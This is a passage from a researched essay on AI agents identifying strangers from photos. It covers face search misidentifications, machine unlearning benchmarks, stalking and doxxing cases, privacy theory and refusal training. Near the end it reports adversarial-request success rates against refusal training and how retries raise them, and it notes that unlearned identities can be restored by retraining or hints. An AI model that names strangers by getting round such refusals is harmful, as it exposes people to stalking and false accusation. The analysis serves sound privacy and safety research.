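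An agent's report on the woman on the train might include a name, an employer, a home town and three race results, each with a link. If the agent has chosen the wrong page, all of these facts can be true of the lookalike. They would fit together because they describe one real person, so their consistency does not show that the agent has named the right one.

A fact raises the odds in the worked example only if it is more likely to be true of the right person than of a wrong one. "Works at a clinic on this train line" can meet that condition because the photograph provides something to compare it with. Nothing in the photograph bears on "Ran a half-marathon in May", so that fact is equally likely for either person, a ratio of 1. Ten such facts would leave an 80 per cent chance at 80 per cent, although they would make the report look much better researched.

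Descriptions of the face can be just as misleading. A trained examiner in Michigan picked Robert Williams from 243 candidates after a search for a watch thief. In a deposition quoted by The Washington Post, she said she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and praised the thickness of his lips and cheeks. Williams was innocent, but her description may well have been accurate, since a lookalike shares many features with the culprit. An agent can produce an equally persuasive list of shared features, as GPT-4o did when it explained false matches.

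People also tend to trust a computer's ranking. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners made more false matches with prints that the computer had placed at the top of its list. An agent that presents one name with a polished argument doesn't even show users that there were other candidates.

The uncertainty of a face match can be lost as the result passes from one document to the next. Police wrongly accused Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, of bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her. The investigator then told two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first case, according to Yu and Wessler. This made an unverified match look like an identification backed by a police investigation. An agent that summarises its own earlier notes could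 similarly leave out that a name came from an unverified face match.

A US court has considered how much such omissions matter. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face search, and prosecutors dropped the case when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The detective denies wrongdoing. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he got Osorio's name.

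## Why does removing memorised identities do little to stop it?

Developers who don't want a model to name people can try to delete the identities it has memorised. The argument that this does little against an agent with a face search engine has five premises:

1. Naming a stranger requires a link between the face and a name.
2. That link is either in the model's weights or outside them, for example on a web page with a captioned photograph.
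3. For most private individuals, the link is only outside.
4. An agent can use an outside link by searching, comparing photographs and reading pages, without having memorised the person.
5. Unlearning removes links from the weights and changes nothing on web pages or in search indexes.

If all five hold, a developer could delete every memorised identity from the passenger's model, and the agent would find the veterinary nurse as easily as before. This would be true even if the unlearning method were perfect, because the model's weights never contained her name.

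Naming a stranger requires a link between their face and their name almost by definition, though the face can hint at which names are likely. Webster and Furon (2025) point out in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* that if a person's race sets them apart from everyone else on a list of names, a model may pick the right name for that reason alone. Such hints can shorten a list, but they cannot single out one nurse.

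### Which faces models memorise

Whether a model memorises a face depends heavily on how often the face appeared with a name in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured this in CLIP, using 30 photographs of each person and 1,000 possible names. They phrased the caption in 21 ways and counted a person as recognised if the right name ranked first with at least one phrasing.

| Captioned pictures of the person | Size of training set | People recognised |
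|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50 | 400 million | about 60% |
| 10 | 2.8 million | about 67% |
| 1 | 2.8 million | 24.9% |

The result for a single picture poses a problem for the argument, because the nurse's staff portrait is also a single captioned picture. But one picture in 2.8 million is the same share of the data as 143 in 400 million, so a lone portrait would probably leave a much weaker trace in a model trained on billions of pictures. The test was also easier than the passenger's task, because the model chose from a list that included the right name and had 30 photographs, while the passenger has only one.

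Webster and Furon ran a harder test, with some 8,000 well-known people and about a million candidate names. The most successful CLIP model named about a third of the people, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent. This required all the available photographs, several hundred per person on average. With ten photographs per person, the share fell to 19 per cent.

The researchers also asked larger models to suggest names for 4,000 people from one photograph of each. GPT-4o suggested about ten names per person, and these included the right name for 52.5 per cent of the people. A second step discarded enough doubtful suggestions that 95 per cent of the remaining names were right, which left 22 per cent of the people named.

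Even famous people differ greatly in how often they appear. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* found well-known names in about 113,000 samples, fewer than three per name on average, but Donald Trump appeared far more often than anyone else.

Text about a person adds little to a model's memory of their face. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on written descriptions did considerably worse when tested on images. Larger models and more varied training examples raised accuracy but did not improve the transfer from text to images. Training on a list of race results that includes the nurse's name would therefore do little to help a model connect her name with her face.

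Nobody knows what share of private individuals a current model could name. Hintersdorf and colleagues used actors partly because testing private individuals might have violated their privacy. Most private individuals probably have too few captioned pictures online for a model to recall them reliably, though someone whose picture many sites have copied could be an exception.

### What an agent can do without memory

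The face search engine finds the photographs, and the web pages supply the name. An agent's memory could therefore matter mainly for comparing photographs, which models do better when they can name the person.

Shahgir and colleagues examined where that advantage comes from. In their four-choice test, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B matched invented people correctly 41.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers directly compared the numbers the model computed internally for each face, the closest match was correct 70.8 per cent of the time at the best stage of processing. The model therefore contained much of the information needed to match strangers but used it poorly in its answers.

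Training can reduce this weakness without teaching the model any identities. When Shahgir and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 pairs of images of abstract squiggles, with no faces or names, its face matching improved by 16 per cent.

*MERLOT Reserve* (2022) also suggests that visual ability doesn't depend on memorising people. Its model was trained on videos, with names included only when they occurred in subtitles. The paper reports that the model was worse than CLIP at choosing the right celebrity from 120 names, but strong at reasoning about what people do in a scene over time.

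A system that can compare people can name someone using a single labelled photograph from outside its weights. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) describes methods for recognising people in photo albums. With one labelled example per person, the methods were right about 67 per cent of the time, and about 35 per cent of the time in a harder version of the test.

### How unlearning works

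Ma and colleagues designed FIUBench, a 2024 test with 400 invented people, so that a model should forget private information linked to a face, such as the name, address and medical history, but still be able to describe the photograph. They reasoned that users have already seen the photograph, so making the model unable to describe it would protect nobody and would damage its visual abilities. Even fully successful unlearning, by this definition, leaves the model able to describe a face and presumably to compare it with another.

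The developer begins with a forget set of questions and answers about the people to be removed, and a retain set about everyone else. In FIUBench, the forget set covered 20 of the 400 people. A developer can therefore remove only people it has listed, and it needs photographs of and facts about each one. The nurse would have to know that a model might have memorised her and ask to be removed.

Training normally reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability:

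loss = average of −log(probability of the correct answer)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 for the right name gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set by adjusting the weights to raise the loss. But the loss has no upper limit, so the process can continue long after the name has become improbable and damage the rest of the model. Gradient difference tries to prevent this by training normally on the retain set at the same time:

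quantity to minimise = −loss(forget set) + loss(retain set)

A related method, KL minimisation, instead penalises changes in the model's predictions about the people in the retain set.

Preference-based methods train a model to favour some answers over others. One of them teaches it to refuse questions about the people in the forget set. Ma and colleagues found that this did little harm to the model's other abilities, but a test for traces of the training data showed that the private knowledge was still in the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the private answer relative to a reference copy of the model, without using a replacement answer. The updates shrink once the probability is well below the reference copy's.

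Other methods change only selected parameters. MMUnlearner updates only those it estimates matter most for the people in the forget set. MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. HFRU changes only the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers. One version uses reinforcement learning to penalise answers containing a forgotten name.

### How well the methods forget

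Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, compared these approaches on ten celebrities whom a small Qwen model could already recognise. They tried to remove three and keep seven. The table shows how the model responded when asked for a name, and when asked whether the photograph showed a particular forgotten person:

| Method | Forgotten people not named | Retained people still named | Forgotten people not confirmed |
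|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.67% | 81.14% | 2.00% |
| Gradient ascent | 100.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| NPO | 99.67% | 4.71% | 99.67% |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00% | 86.86% | 59.00% |
| HFRU | 99.67% | 99.14% | 96.00% |

Gradient ascent removed the three celebrities along with everyone else, and the model's average score on four general tests fell from 59.92 to 46.60. MMUnlearner stopped the model from producing the names, but when a question supplied the right name, the model still confirmed it in 41 per cent of cases. HFRU did well on every measure, but the same research group developed it, and three people are a small sample.

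Forgotten names can also come back. Retraining a model on 1 per cent of the photographs of the forgotten people, 15 pictures at most, undid more than 80 per cent of the forgetting by SLUG, another selective method. MMUnlearner weakened substantially only after retraining on half of the photographs. Hints in the question, such as the person's profession, also weakened some methods. They reduced the share of photographs for which SLUG kept the name hidden from 95.67 to 67.33 per cent, while HFRU's share stayed at 99.67 per cent.

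*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a person can remain recoverable after a model has stopped answering direct questions about them. Its benchmark, IDUnlearn-Bench, from September 2026, contains 60 invented people with about 24 images each, expanded from profiles in the team's earlier MultiPriv test. The team trained six models on the profiles, applied seven families of unlearning methods, and tested the results with 4,860 questions kept out of training.

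In one case they used a version of MMUnlearner that updates only the language part of the model to remove five people from Qwen3-VL-4B. The table shows the percentage of questions about those five that the model answered correctly:

| Type of question | Before learning the profiles | After learning them | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an attribute of the person | 10.48% | 98.57% | 44.76% |
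| Identifying the person from an attribute, record or image | 20.91% | 70.00% | 49.09% |
| Reconstructing identity from several clues | 24.44% | 71.11% | 75.56% |
| Binding two observations to one person | 0.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Recall of attributes fell by more than half, but the model could still reconstruct identities from relationships, attributes and images. The slight rise in reconstruction means little, because the model answered only two more of the 45 questions correctly than before. It matters more that the score stayed far above the 24.44 per cent from before training. One possible reason for the high score is that some questions concerned relationships with people the model was supposed to remember.

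How much the model seemed to have forgotten also depended on the direction of the question. Of the facts it had originally known in both directions, it could still give the attribute for 40 per cent when told the person, but could name the person for all of them when told the attribute. A developer who asked only for attributes would overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

The "binding" score doesn't show whether general visual matching survives unlearning. It measures whether the model still connects observations that it learned to associate with one person, such as two face images, or a face and a document. Every pair in the test belonged to the same person, so a model that always answered yes would score 100 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for all 480 pairs before it had learned anything about these people. Qwen3-VL-8B scored zero at that stage, although it matches ordinary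 face photographs well in other tests.

Some methods removed more of the memorised information but damaged other knowledge. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the same version of MMUnlearner reduced recall of attributes to 14.29 per cent and reconstruction to 33.33 per cent, not far above the 28.89 per cent from before training. But it also reduced recall of facts about the other 55 people from 100 to 64.03 per cent. Another method, R2MU, returned the 4-billion-parameter model almost to its state before training by making it forget nearly everything it had learned about everyone.

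### Preventing memorisation during training

Developers can instead try to keep identities out of a model's weights. Faces in DataComp, a large collection of web images, were blurred before models were trained on it. Webster and Furon found that one of these models could still name 36.25 per cent of people at 95 per cent precision from pictures showing the head and a little of its surroundings. When they cropped the pictures strictly to the face, the figure fell to 2.11 per cent. A model trained on a different collection without blurring named 44.78 per cent from the wider pictures and 25.91 per cent from the face alone. Blurring may therefore have prevented much of the memorisation of faces while still letting the model link names to features such as hair. However, another model trained on blurred faces named 6.14 per cent with either crop.

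Filtering the training data is a more thorough approach. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of text models, tested it by removing documents on chosen subjects. The strictest version removed between 8 and 9 per cent of all documents. The study reports that adding a further safeguard to a strictly filtered model made it better at resisting in-context attacks, which supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, so filtering alone evidently did not stop all such attacks. Likewise, when an agent opens the nurse's staff page, her name enters the model's context even if it was filtered out of the training data.

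### An inference that nobody has tested

No published study appears to have given a vision-language model a search tool after unlearning and measured whether it could still name people. Lin and colleagues supplied hints but no web pages. Sun and colleagues assumed an adversary who could only question the model, using evidence from the benchmark. The claim that unlearning would do little to stop an agent is therefore an inference from how the agent's parts work.

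The inference is strong for people who are not in the forget set. Unlearning somebody else does not change the index that contains the nurse's portrait, and a model can read a name it has never memorised. The main uncertainty is whether unlearning would damage other abilities. Gradient ascent as destructive as in the celebrity test might leave the model unable to operate a search tool or compare two photographs, but a developer would be unlikely to release such a model.

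The inference is weaker for people whom the developer has deliberately removed. A method that makes a name improbable might also make the model less likely to repeat the name after reading it on a page. Changes to the vision encoder could make the model worse at comparing photographs of the forgotten person. One version of HFRU trains the encoder with incorrect labels, which distorts how it represents the people to be forgotten. Neither effect would protect the nurse unless she were among the people removed.

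A proper test would run the same agent and face search engine with a model before and after unlearning. It would use consenting people, some in the forget set and some who were never in the training data. It would count wrong names separately from failures to name anyone, because unlearning could change one without changing the other.

### Removing face comparison itself

If deleting memorised names still lets an agent identify strangers, a developer might try to remove its ability to compare faces. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tried this on vision encoders in *From Measurement to Mitigation*. They work for Persona, an identity-verification company. Some of its customers want to detect reused or manipulated images without identifying anybody by their face.

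Their method averages the encoder's numbers over 20 photographs of each person, which cancels out much of the variation in pose, lighting and background. The remaining differences between people's averages show which directions in the data distinguish one person from another. The method removes the strongest of these directions from every image:

cleaned image numbers = original numbers − the part that lies along the identity directions

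For CLIP, it removed 192 of 512 dimensions. The table shows how many same-person pairs a simple matching program could find from the encoder's numbers at a target false match rate of 0.01 per cent. The last column gives results for the specialised network ArcFace as a comparison.

| Photograph collection | CLIP before | CLIP after | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 19.8% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 14.1% | 2.3% | 79.6% |

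The 13.0 per cent of pairs still found after the removal is a strong signal, since guessing would find only about 0.01 per cent, although George and colleagues describe what remains as close to chance. The exact figures are uncertain because the CelebA test had about 6,400 different-person pairs, too few to measure a false match rate of one in 10,000. The mathematical argument for the method covers only simple, linear matching programs. A small neural network found almost nothing after the removal, but the researchers warn that a more capable one might find more. They did not test the method inside a complete vision-language model.

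By one measure, CLIP lost little of its other abilities, keeping 98.3 per cent of its earlier accuracy at classifying everyday images when it compared each one with labelled examples. But classification tests whether a model can tell what kind of thing a picture shows, and the abilities most at risk depend on telling which individual it shows. *Illuminating Visual Identity in Universal Multimodal Embeddings* (2026) lists these as finding a particular object or person in a collection, recognising them in another image, and keeping them consistent in AI-generated pictures. Sorting a family's photographs by person would also suffer.

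Removing the ability to compare faces as well would be more likely to damage a model's other abilities. The squiggle experiment suggests that comparing faces draws partly on a general ability to compare shapes. Shahgir and colleagues list medical diagnosis and detecting changes in video among the uses of such comparisons. A developer would have to remove the ability for human faces while preserving it for scans, products and animals, and nobody has shown that this is possible in a complete model.

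Even successful removal might not help much, because the face search engine has already compared the faces with a specialised network. In the previous section's worked example, the agent checked ten expected wrong candidates and 0.54 right ones by comparing photographs and then considering context. Leaving out the agent's visual check changes the result as follows:

| Agent's visual check | Right candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Share that are right |
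|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 10% of wrong candidates | 0.389 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong candidates | 0.389 | 0.10 | 80% |
| None | 0.432 | 0.20 | 68% |

Without face comparison, slightly more right candidates survive, because the agent no longer rejects any of them by mistake, but the number of wrong candidates rises two- to tenfold. A careful agent that required 90 per cent confidence would then name nobody. A careless one that named every surviving candidate would still find the nurse about as often, but it would do more harm because it would accuse more people who merely look like her.

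### What removing identities does achieve

The value of unlearning depends on who is in the photograph and which tools the model has. Let m be the chance that the model's memory supplies the right name and s the chance that a search does. If the two are independent,

chance of finding the right name = 1 − (1 − m) × (1 − s)

Complete unlearning sets m to zero. The success rates in the next table are assumptions. Memory works 50 per cent of the time for a well-known actor and 1 per cent of the time for the nurse. A search succeeds 90 per cent of the time for the actor and 40 per cent for the nurse, roughly as in the worked example.

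| Person and tools | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, model alone | 50% | 0% |
| Actor, with face search | 95% | 90% |
| Nurse, model alone | 1% | 0% |
| Nurse, with face search | 40.6% | 40% |

Unlearning makes the greatest difference for well-known people when the model has no tools. Many people use models this way, and an open model on a laptop may have no connection to a face search engine. Unlearning can also withstand at least some attempts to get around it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a text model's score on the forgotten material fell from 78.90 to zero, and putting five examples in the prompt raised it only to 0.01. Those examples did not give the model the answer, whereas a search result can.

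Removing memorised identities may protect people of modest fame more than it protects actors. A local politician may have a few dozen captioned pictures online, enough for a model to memorise their face but too few for most strangers to recognise it. Without that memory, the model can't name the politician to anyone who uploads a picture. A curious stranger would have to find and perhaps pay for a face search, which some people would not bother to do.

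Unlearning can also deprive an agent of its first guess. In the film-poster example, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the actor and used the name to choose its first searches. An agent with only ordinary web search and no remembered name must find another clue, such as a caption or a sign in the background. It may fail even if dozens of pages name the person, because it can't use the face to find them.

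## Who looks up strangers' faces, and what has come of it?

PimEyes tells customers to search only for themselves, but Bellingcat notes that it does nothing to stop them from uploading other people's photographs. Much of the benefit of face search and most of its documented harm have come from people breaking that rule.

### Journalists and investigators

During the war in Ukraine, US and British media published a photograph of a man in military uniform and described him as a retired Russian major general, back on duty. Fact-checkers at the Belgian magazine Knack searched for his face on PimEyes and found nothing, but the search did identify two other people in the picture. The lack of a match could not disprove the claim, but according to GIJN's *Facial Recognition Made Easy*, a guide for investigative journalists, further research revealed that he was a former border guard.

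In May 2022, the Russian news outlet IStories helped identify a soldier involved in the killing of nine unarmed civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. His face came from surveillance footage, and the journalists searched for it with FindClone, a Russian service that finds faces on the social network VKontakte. They called his wife, who said the photograph was fake. AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters* describes this case and several others from Russia. Researchers also used FindClone to find the social media pages of dead or captured Russian soldiers, and asked the soldiers' relatives what they knew about their fates.

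German journalists working with Bellingcat used PimEyes to search for Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the militant Red Army Faction who had long been in hiding, and found pictures of her on Facebook. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* links this success to the German government's plan to let federal police use face search engines. Silverman (2025) reports in *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* that face search had become a core tool for many investigators by May 2025.

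Experienced investigators also make mistakes with face search. In March 2022, the Russian Embassy in London posted a video of a woman who said she was in the besieged city of Mariupol. Half an hour later, the Dutch journalist Henk van Ess, who also wrote the GIJN guide, publicly identified her as a woman from Magadan, in Russia's far east. He had relied on a PimEyes result and a similarity score from Microsoft's software. He later posted that the match was wrong, but when AlgorithmWatch wrote about it, the thread still contained the Magadan woman's picture and a link to a summer camp she had once attended.

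### People with a personal reason to search

PimEyes defends its indexing of pornography sites by pointing to customers who want to find intimate images posted without their consent. In 2022, a computer engineer used the service to discover explicit pictures of herself that she had not known were online. TRT World's *How a scarily accurate face recognition tool can cause privacy concerns* reports that she bought a plan for $299.99 a month to hide them from other users, which she considered extortion. PimEyes refunded the money, pointed to its free tool for hiding images and told her it had removed possible results showing her face. About a month later, journalists could still find the explicit pictures through the service, as could anyone else who uploaded a photo of her face.

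Several face search services advertise to people who suspect a romance fraud. FaceCheck.ID, for example, promises on its *Reverse Image Search* page to uncover fake dating profiles. A search may expose a fraudster who uses stolen pictures by finding the same face under another name, but independent accounts of this happening are hard to find.

Checking up on a date can also expose the person in the photograph. Clubic's *9 millions de photos exposées* reports that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found 9,042,977 image files from the search service ClarityCheck in online storage that had no password. They included profile pictures of adults, teenagers and children. The company secured the files after the magazine WIRED contacted it in July 2026, but disputes that they were publicly exposed.

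Blind people could use face recognition to learn who is in front of them, though there is little evidence that they do. Android Authority summarises a New York Times report that Meta considered introducing a feature called "Name Tag" for its smart glasses at a conference for blind people. Meta did not launch it there. The students who built I-XRAY suggested to Henkel and Kremer that a modified version could help people with Alzheimer's disease recognise relatives. Both groups would probably gain most from recognising people they already know, which requires only a small private album of labelled photographs. Naming a stranger on a train would require an index of strangers' faces whether the passenger was blind or sighted, and a sighted passenger has no better claim to the name than a blind one.

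### Stalking and exposure

A Washington Post investigation from May 2021, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found PimEyes subscribers on the forum 4chan offering to search for any face that other users posted. According to the security researcher Aaron DeVera, almost all the photographs showed girls and women. They came from social media or dating profiles, or had been taken secretly in public. In October 2020, one user posted a collage about a teacher that included her driving licence, home address and a picture of her in her classroom. The newspaper could not establish whether PimEyes had found all the pictures or whether they all showed the same woman.

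Later warnings describe the same danger. In 2022, Big Brother Watch's *Pimeyes, a facial “search engine” could be used by stalkers* quoted the campaign group's legal officer, who said the links in PimEyes' search results could reveal where a person works or roughly where they live. PimEyes replied that the tool was not for surveillance of others. The Cook County State's Attorney (2024), the chief prosecutor for the Chicago area, said people had used PimEyes for cyberstalking and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose them). PimEyes' chief executive has also acknowledged some abuse, and IAPP reports that the company deleted 200 accounts over inappropriate searches for children.

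The most organised campaign on record began in February 2019, when users of the anonymous Russian forum 2ch discovered FindClone. They used it to find the VKontakte pages of women from pornographic videos and escort sites. They also advised one another on how to expose the women, including by messaging their relatives and their children's school friends. That December, a member of an online forum for escorts warned others about this.

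Such attacks do not always involve face search. In 2020, users of 2ch exposed actresses from a pornographic film, and AlgorithmWatch found no sign that they had used face recognition. A feminist who received death threats for defending the actresses argued that people had managed to harass women for years without these tools.

### Vigilantes, protesters and police

Some people name strangers to entertain an audience. In September 2023, 404 Media's *The End of Privacy is a Taylor Swift Fan TikTok Account* described an account with 90,000 followers that used face search to identify ordinary people, many of them from other viral videos. One person it identified felt "a bit violated". TikTok told the reporters that the account broke no rules because it appeared to use only public information, although Allyn notes that the platform bans personal information that could lead to stalking. A week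 later, 404 Media reported that the owner had deleted dozens of videos after the coverage, apparently by choice.

Volunteers with a more serious purpose searched for participants in the attack on the US Capitol. One, a photo researcher in London, found a suspect's ten-year-old mugshot with one of his first searches. But the volunteers also accused innocent people, as described earlier.

In Moscow, both sides of a political conflict named their opponents. On 27 July 2019, police beat people demonstrating for democratic elections, and an anti-corruption project began posting the officers' names and VKontakte profiles. The head of a research group suggested that the project had used FindClone and an image search by the Russian company Yandex. Several officers reported threats, and the city's police chief reportedly ordered staff to delete online photographs showing their faces. Within days,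 a website was publishing what it said were the demonstrators' names and profiles. According to the political scientist Anatoly Reshetnikov, police later hid their faces at protests and used face recognition to find activists, whom they arrested at home.

A similar dispute began in the United States in 2025 over officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) who wear masks during arrests. In *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, Ng describes a project run by Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands. His group uses AI to generate a picture of what an officer's whole face might look like, and volunteers then run it through services such as PimEyes. Skinner estimated that they had named at least 20 masked officers. He said that about 60 per cent of the results led to the wrong person, and that volunteers checked matches by other means before publishing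 a name.

ICE did not comment on whether the names were right. In November 2025, Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator’s claims of enabling ICE doxing* found no independently verified case in which PimEyes had identified a federal officer in this way. The identifications therefore rest on Skinner's account. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, whose bill would criminalise naming federal officers with intent to obstruct their work, says that death threats against ICE officers have risen by 8,000 per cent. That figure does not show how many threats resulted from a face search.

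### Searches by hand and by agents

In all of these cases, people ran the searches themselves. Even in Skinner's project, which used AI to generate faces, volunteers uploaded the pictures and checked the results.

There are far fewer recorded cases involving agents. I-XRAY was a demonstration, and the use of agents to identify anonymous writers was a research experiment. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a stalker using an agent to identify someone by their face. AI has featured in other kinds of stalking cases. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) covers federal charges over a months-long campaign that allegedly included fake accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images. In that account, AI was used to produce the abuse rather than to find the victim.

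The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because victims often cannot tell how a stalker found them, and a court may have no reason to ask whether a person or an agent opened the web pages. The labour that an agent saves could matter in cases like those on 2ch, where someone offered to use up 40 remaining FindClone searches on other people's requests, and somebody still had to read the pages behind each result.

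### Why a request seldom shows its purpose

A fact-checker and a stalker can send an agent the same photograph and ask who it shows. The request is evidence of a harmful purpose only if harmful users are more likely than others to send it. Suppose one in 20 users who search for strangers means harm. If both groups are equally likely to send the request, the chance that a user who sends it means harm is still one in 20. Adding "I am a journalist" changes little, because anyone can type it. If harmful users learn that the phrase works, they may use it more often than journalists do.

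A police officer in Evansville, Indiana, used Clearview AI between April and December 2023 to search for people who had nothing to do with his work. American City & County's *Evansville police to add safeguards after officer’s ‘misuse’ of AI software* (2024) reports that he entered the case number of a real incident to disguise the searches. The department put him on paid leave, then suspended him without pay for 21 days. He later resigned.

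Violent husbands have used missing person reports to find wives who fled to Moscow. Police then used the city's face recognition cameras to search for the women, according to a lawyer and the head of a shelter who spoke to AlgorithmWatch. Such a report would not show whether the husband was violent, and the lawyer said police searched even when a woman had asked them not to look for her.

Face search companies mostly rely on users to be honest. PimEyes told CNN in 2021 that it could not verify who was searching for a given face, according to ABC17 News. ClarityCheck asks users to certify that they have permission to upload a photograph. Fowler considers this absurd because people do not usually need to identify someone they already know.

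A user's pattern of searches can reveal misuse that a single search would not. The Record's *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons* reports that Evansville's police department audited its searches before renewing the contract and found that the officer had run far more than his work could explain. PimEyes also looks for suspicious patterns, and told Senator Blackburn that it had blocked 6,998 accounts between January and November 2025. Outside reports accounted for only 0.08 per cent of its 14,424 enforcement actions, or about 12. People seldom learn that someone has searched for their face, so the small number of reports need not mean that misuse is rare.

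### Contextual integrity

Many of these searches used only public photographs, so the distinction between public and private information cannot explain what was wrong with some of them. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an account called contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

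A flow of information has five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. A change in any of them can break the norms. Nissenbaum allows exceptions, because a new flow may serve the purposes of a setting better than the old one.

The campaign against women on escort sites changed four of the five:

| Feature | Escort profile | Exposure by forum users |
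|---|---|---|
| About | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | An anonymous stranger |
| Receiver | Possible clients | Her family and her children's school friends |
| Kind of information | Her face and services | Her face and services, linked to her personal profile |
| Terms | Arranging paid work | Harassment and blackmail |

The breach is clear even if the escort profile and the VKontakte page were both public, and neither setting has a purpose that justifies it.

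The Moscow police officers are a harder case. A common norm of policing is that the public can identify an officer who uses force, so that complaints can be investigated. Publishing the name of an officer who beat a demonstrator arguably follows that norm, especially if official complaints lead nowhere. Linking to the officer's VKontakte profile goes further, because it can expose friends and relatives who had no part in the beating. Skinner publishes names without addresses and discourages doxxing, but he acknowledges that a name is enough to lead to an officer's personal data.

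Contextual integrity can therefore clarify what people disagree about, but it does not settle whose norms should prevail. It is also hard for an agent to apply, because the agent would need to know who will receive the name and on what terms, and the person asking may conceal both.

### Should anyone be able to search?

Supporters of a ban object to the index however people use it. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, argues that PimEyes intrudes on the fundamental rights of many millions of people and invites stalking and intimidation. This argument is stronger because operators who can't tell why someone is searching can't serve fact-checkers without also serving stalkers. European Union law already prohibits building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, though nobody has enforced this against PimEyes. An effective ban would also have hindered the identification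 of the soldier in Bucha.

A ban on public search could leave the technology in the hands of the state. The Russian company NTechLab released a face search app in 2016, and people used it to expose sex workers and protesters. Two years later, the company announced that it would withdraw the app. It also sold its algorithm to customers including Moscow's government, for cameras that police later used against protesters. Some Russian digital rights activists worry more about a state monopoly on face search than about FindClone. The German government's plan for police face search raises a similar concern, though Germany's institutions are very different from Russia's.

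Licensing would allow some people to search and exclude others. Few have set out a full proposal, but the London photo researcher who looked for Capitol rioters thinks governments should regulate such tools before the public gets them. Senator Blackburn's office supports police use of face recognition but opposes the public using it to identify ICE officers. A licence can require search records, which make abuse easier to detect. The Evansville audit did detect an officer's abuse, but the officer had authorised access and misused it for about eight months. Somebody must also decide who qualifies for a licence, and the Russian authorities would be very unlikely to license journalists investigating Russian soldiers.

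People looking for intimate images of themselves only need to search for their own faces, and a service could check that the face they upload is theirs. PimEyes already asks for a selfie and a redacted identity document from anyone who wants their pictures removed from its results, but it only asks people who want to search to tick a few boxes.

PimEyes argues that public photographs may be searched. Its owner, Gobronidze, points out that anyone can open the pages it links to. He says people could still identify someone without the service, through social media, public archives and data brokers. Senator Blackburn replied that PimEyes "discovers, recovers, concentrates, and links information once scattered". Her description fits the case of the women on escort sites, whose profiles had been separate until somebody searched for their faces.

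Others defend open access on practical grounds. A developer of similar tools told The Washington Post in 2021 that nobody could stop people from crawling the web and running freely available face recognition code. That may be true of skilled programmers, but even a small obstacle seems to matter to many people. FindClone cost about five dollars a month, and users of 2ch still asked strangers to run their searches for them.

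## What can the makers of models and agents do?

Small obstacles deter some people from looking up strangers, and the company that makes a model or an agent can create several. It can train the model to refuse, forbid certain uses in its terms, restrict the agent's tools, or alter pictures before the model receives them.

### Training a model to refuse

Unlearning tries to remove a name from a model's weights, while refusal training leaves the name there and teaches the model not to reveal it. Developers collect requests that the model should decline and train it to favour a refusal over an answer.

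OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports how well this worked for requests to identify a person from an image. OpenAI also trained these models to refuse ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that a picture cannot support, such as what job a woman has. It tested them and an older model, o1, with plain requests and with adversarial ones designed to defeat the training. A score of 1 means that the model always refused:

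| Type of request | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a person, plain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identify a person, adversarial | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ungrounded inference, plain | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

A score of 0.95 means that about one adversarial request in 20 succeeded, and a determined user can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success,

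chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (refusal rate)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once in 40 per cent of cases with o3, 72 per cent with o4-mini and 93 per cent with o1. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse similar ones, and the provider may notice the pattern. Still, refusal training works much better against someone who casually asks once than against someone who keeps trying.

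A user who gets past a refusal may still get a wrong name. The veterinary nurse's name is probably not in the model's weights, so refusal matters for her mainly when the model is part of an agent that can search. The card does not specify whether the models could use search tools in this test.

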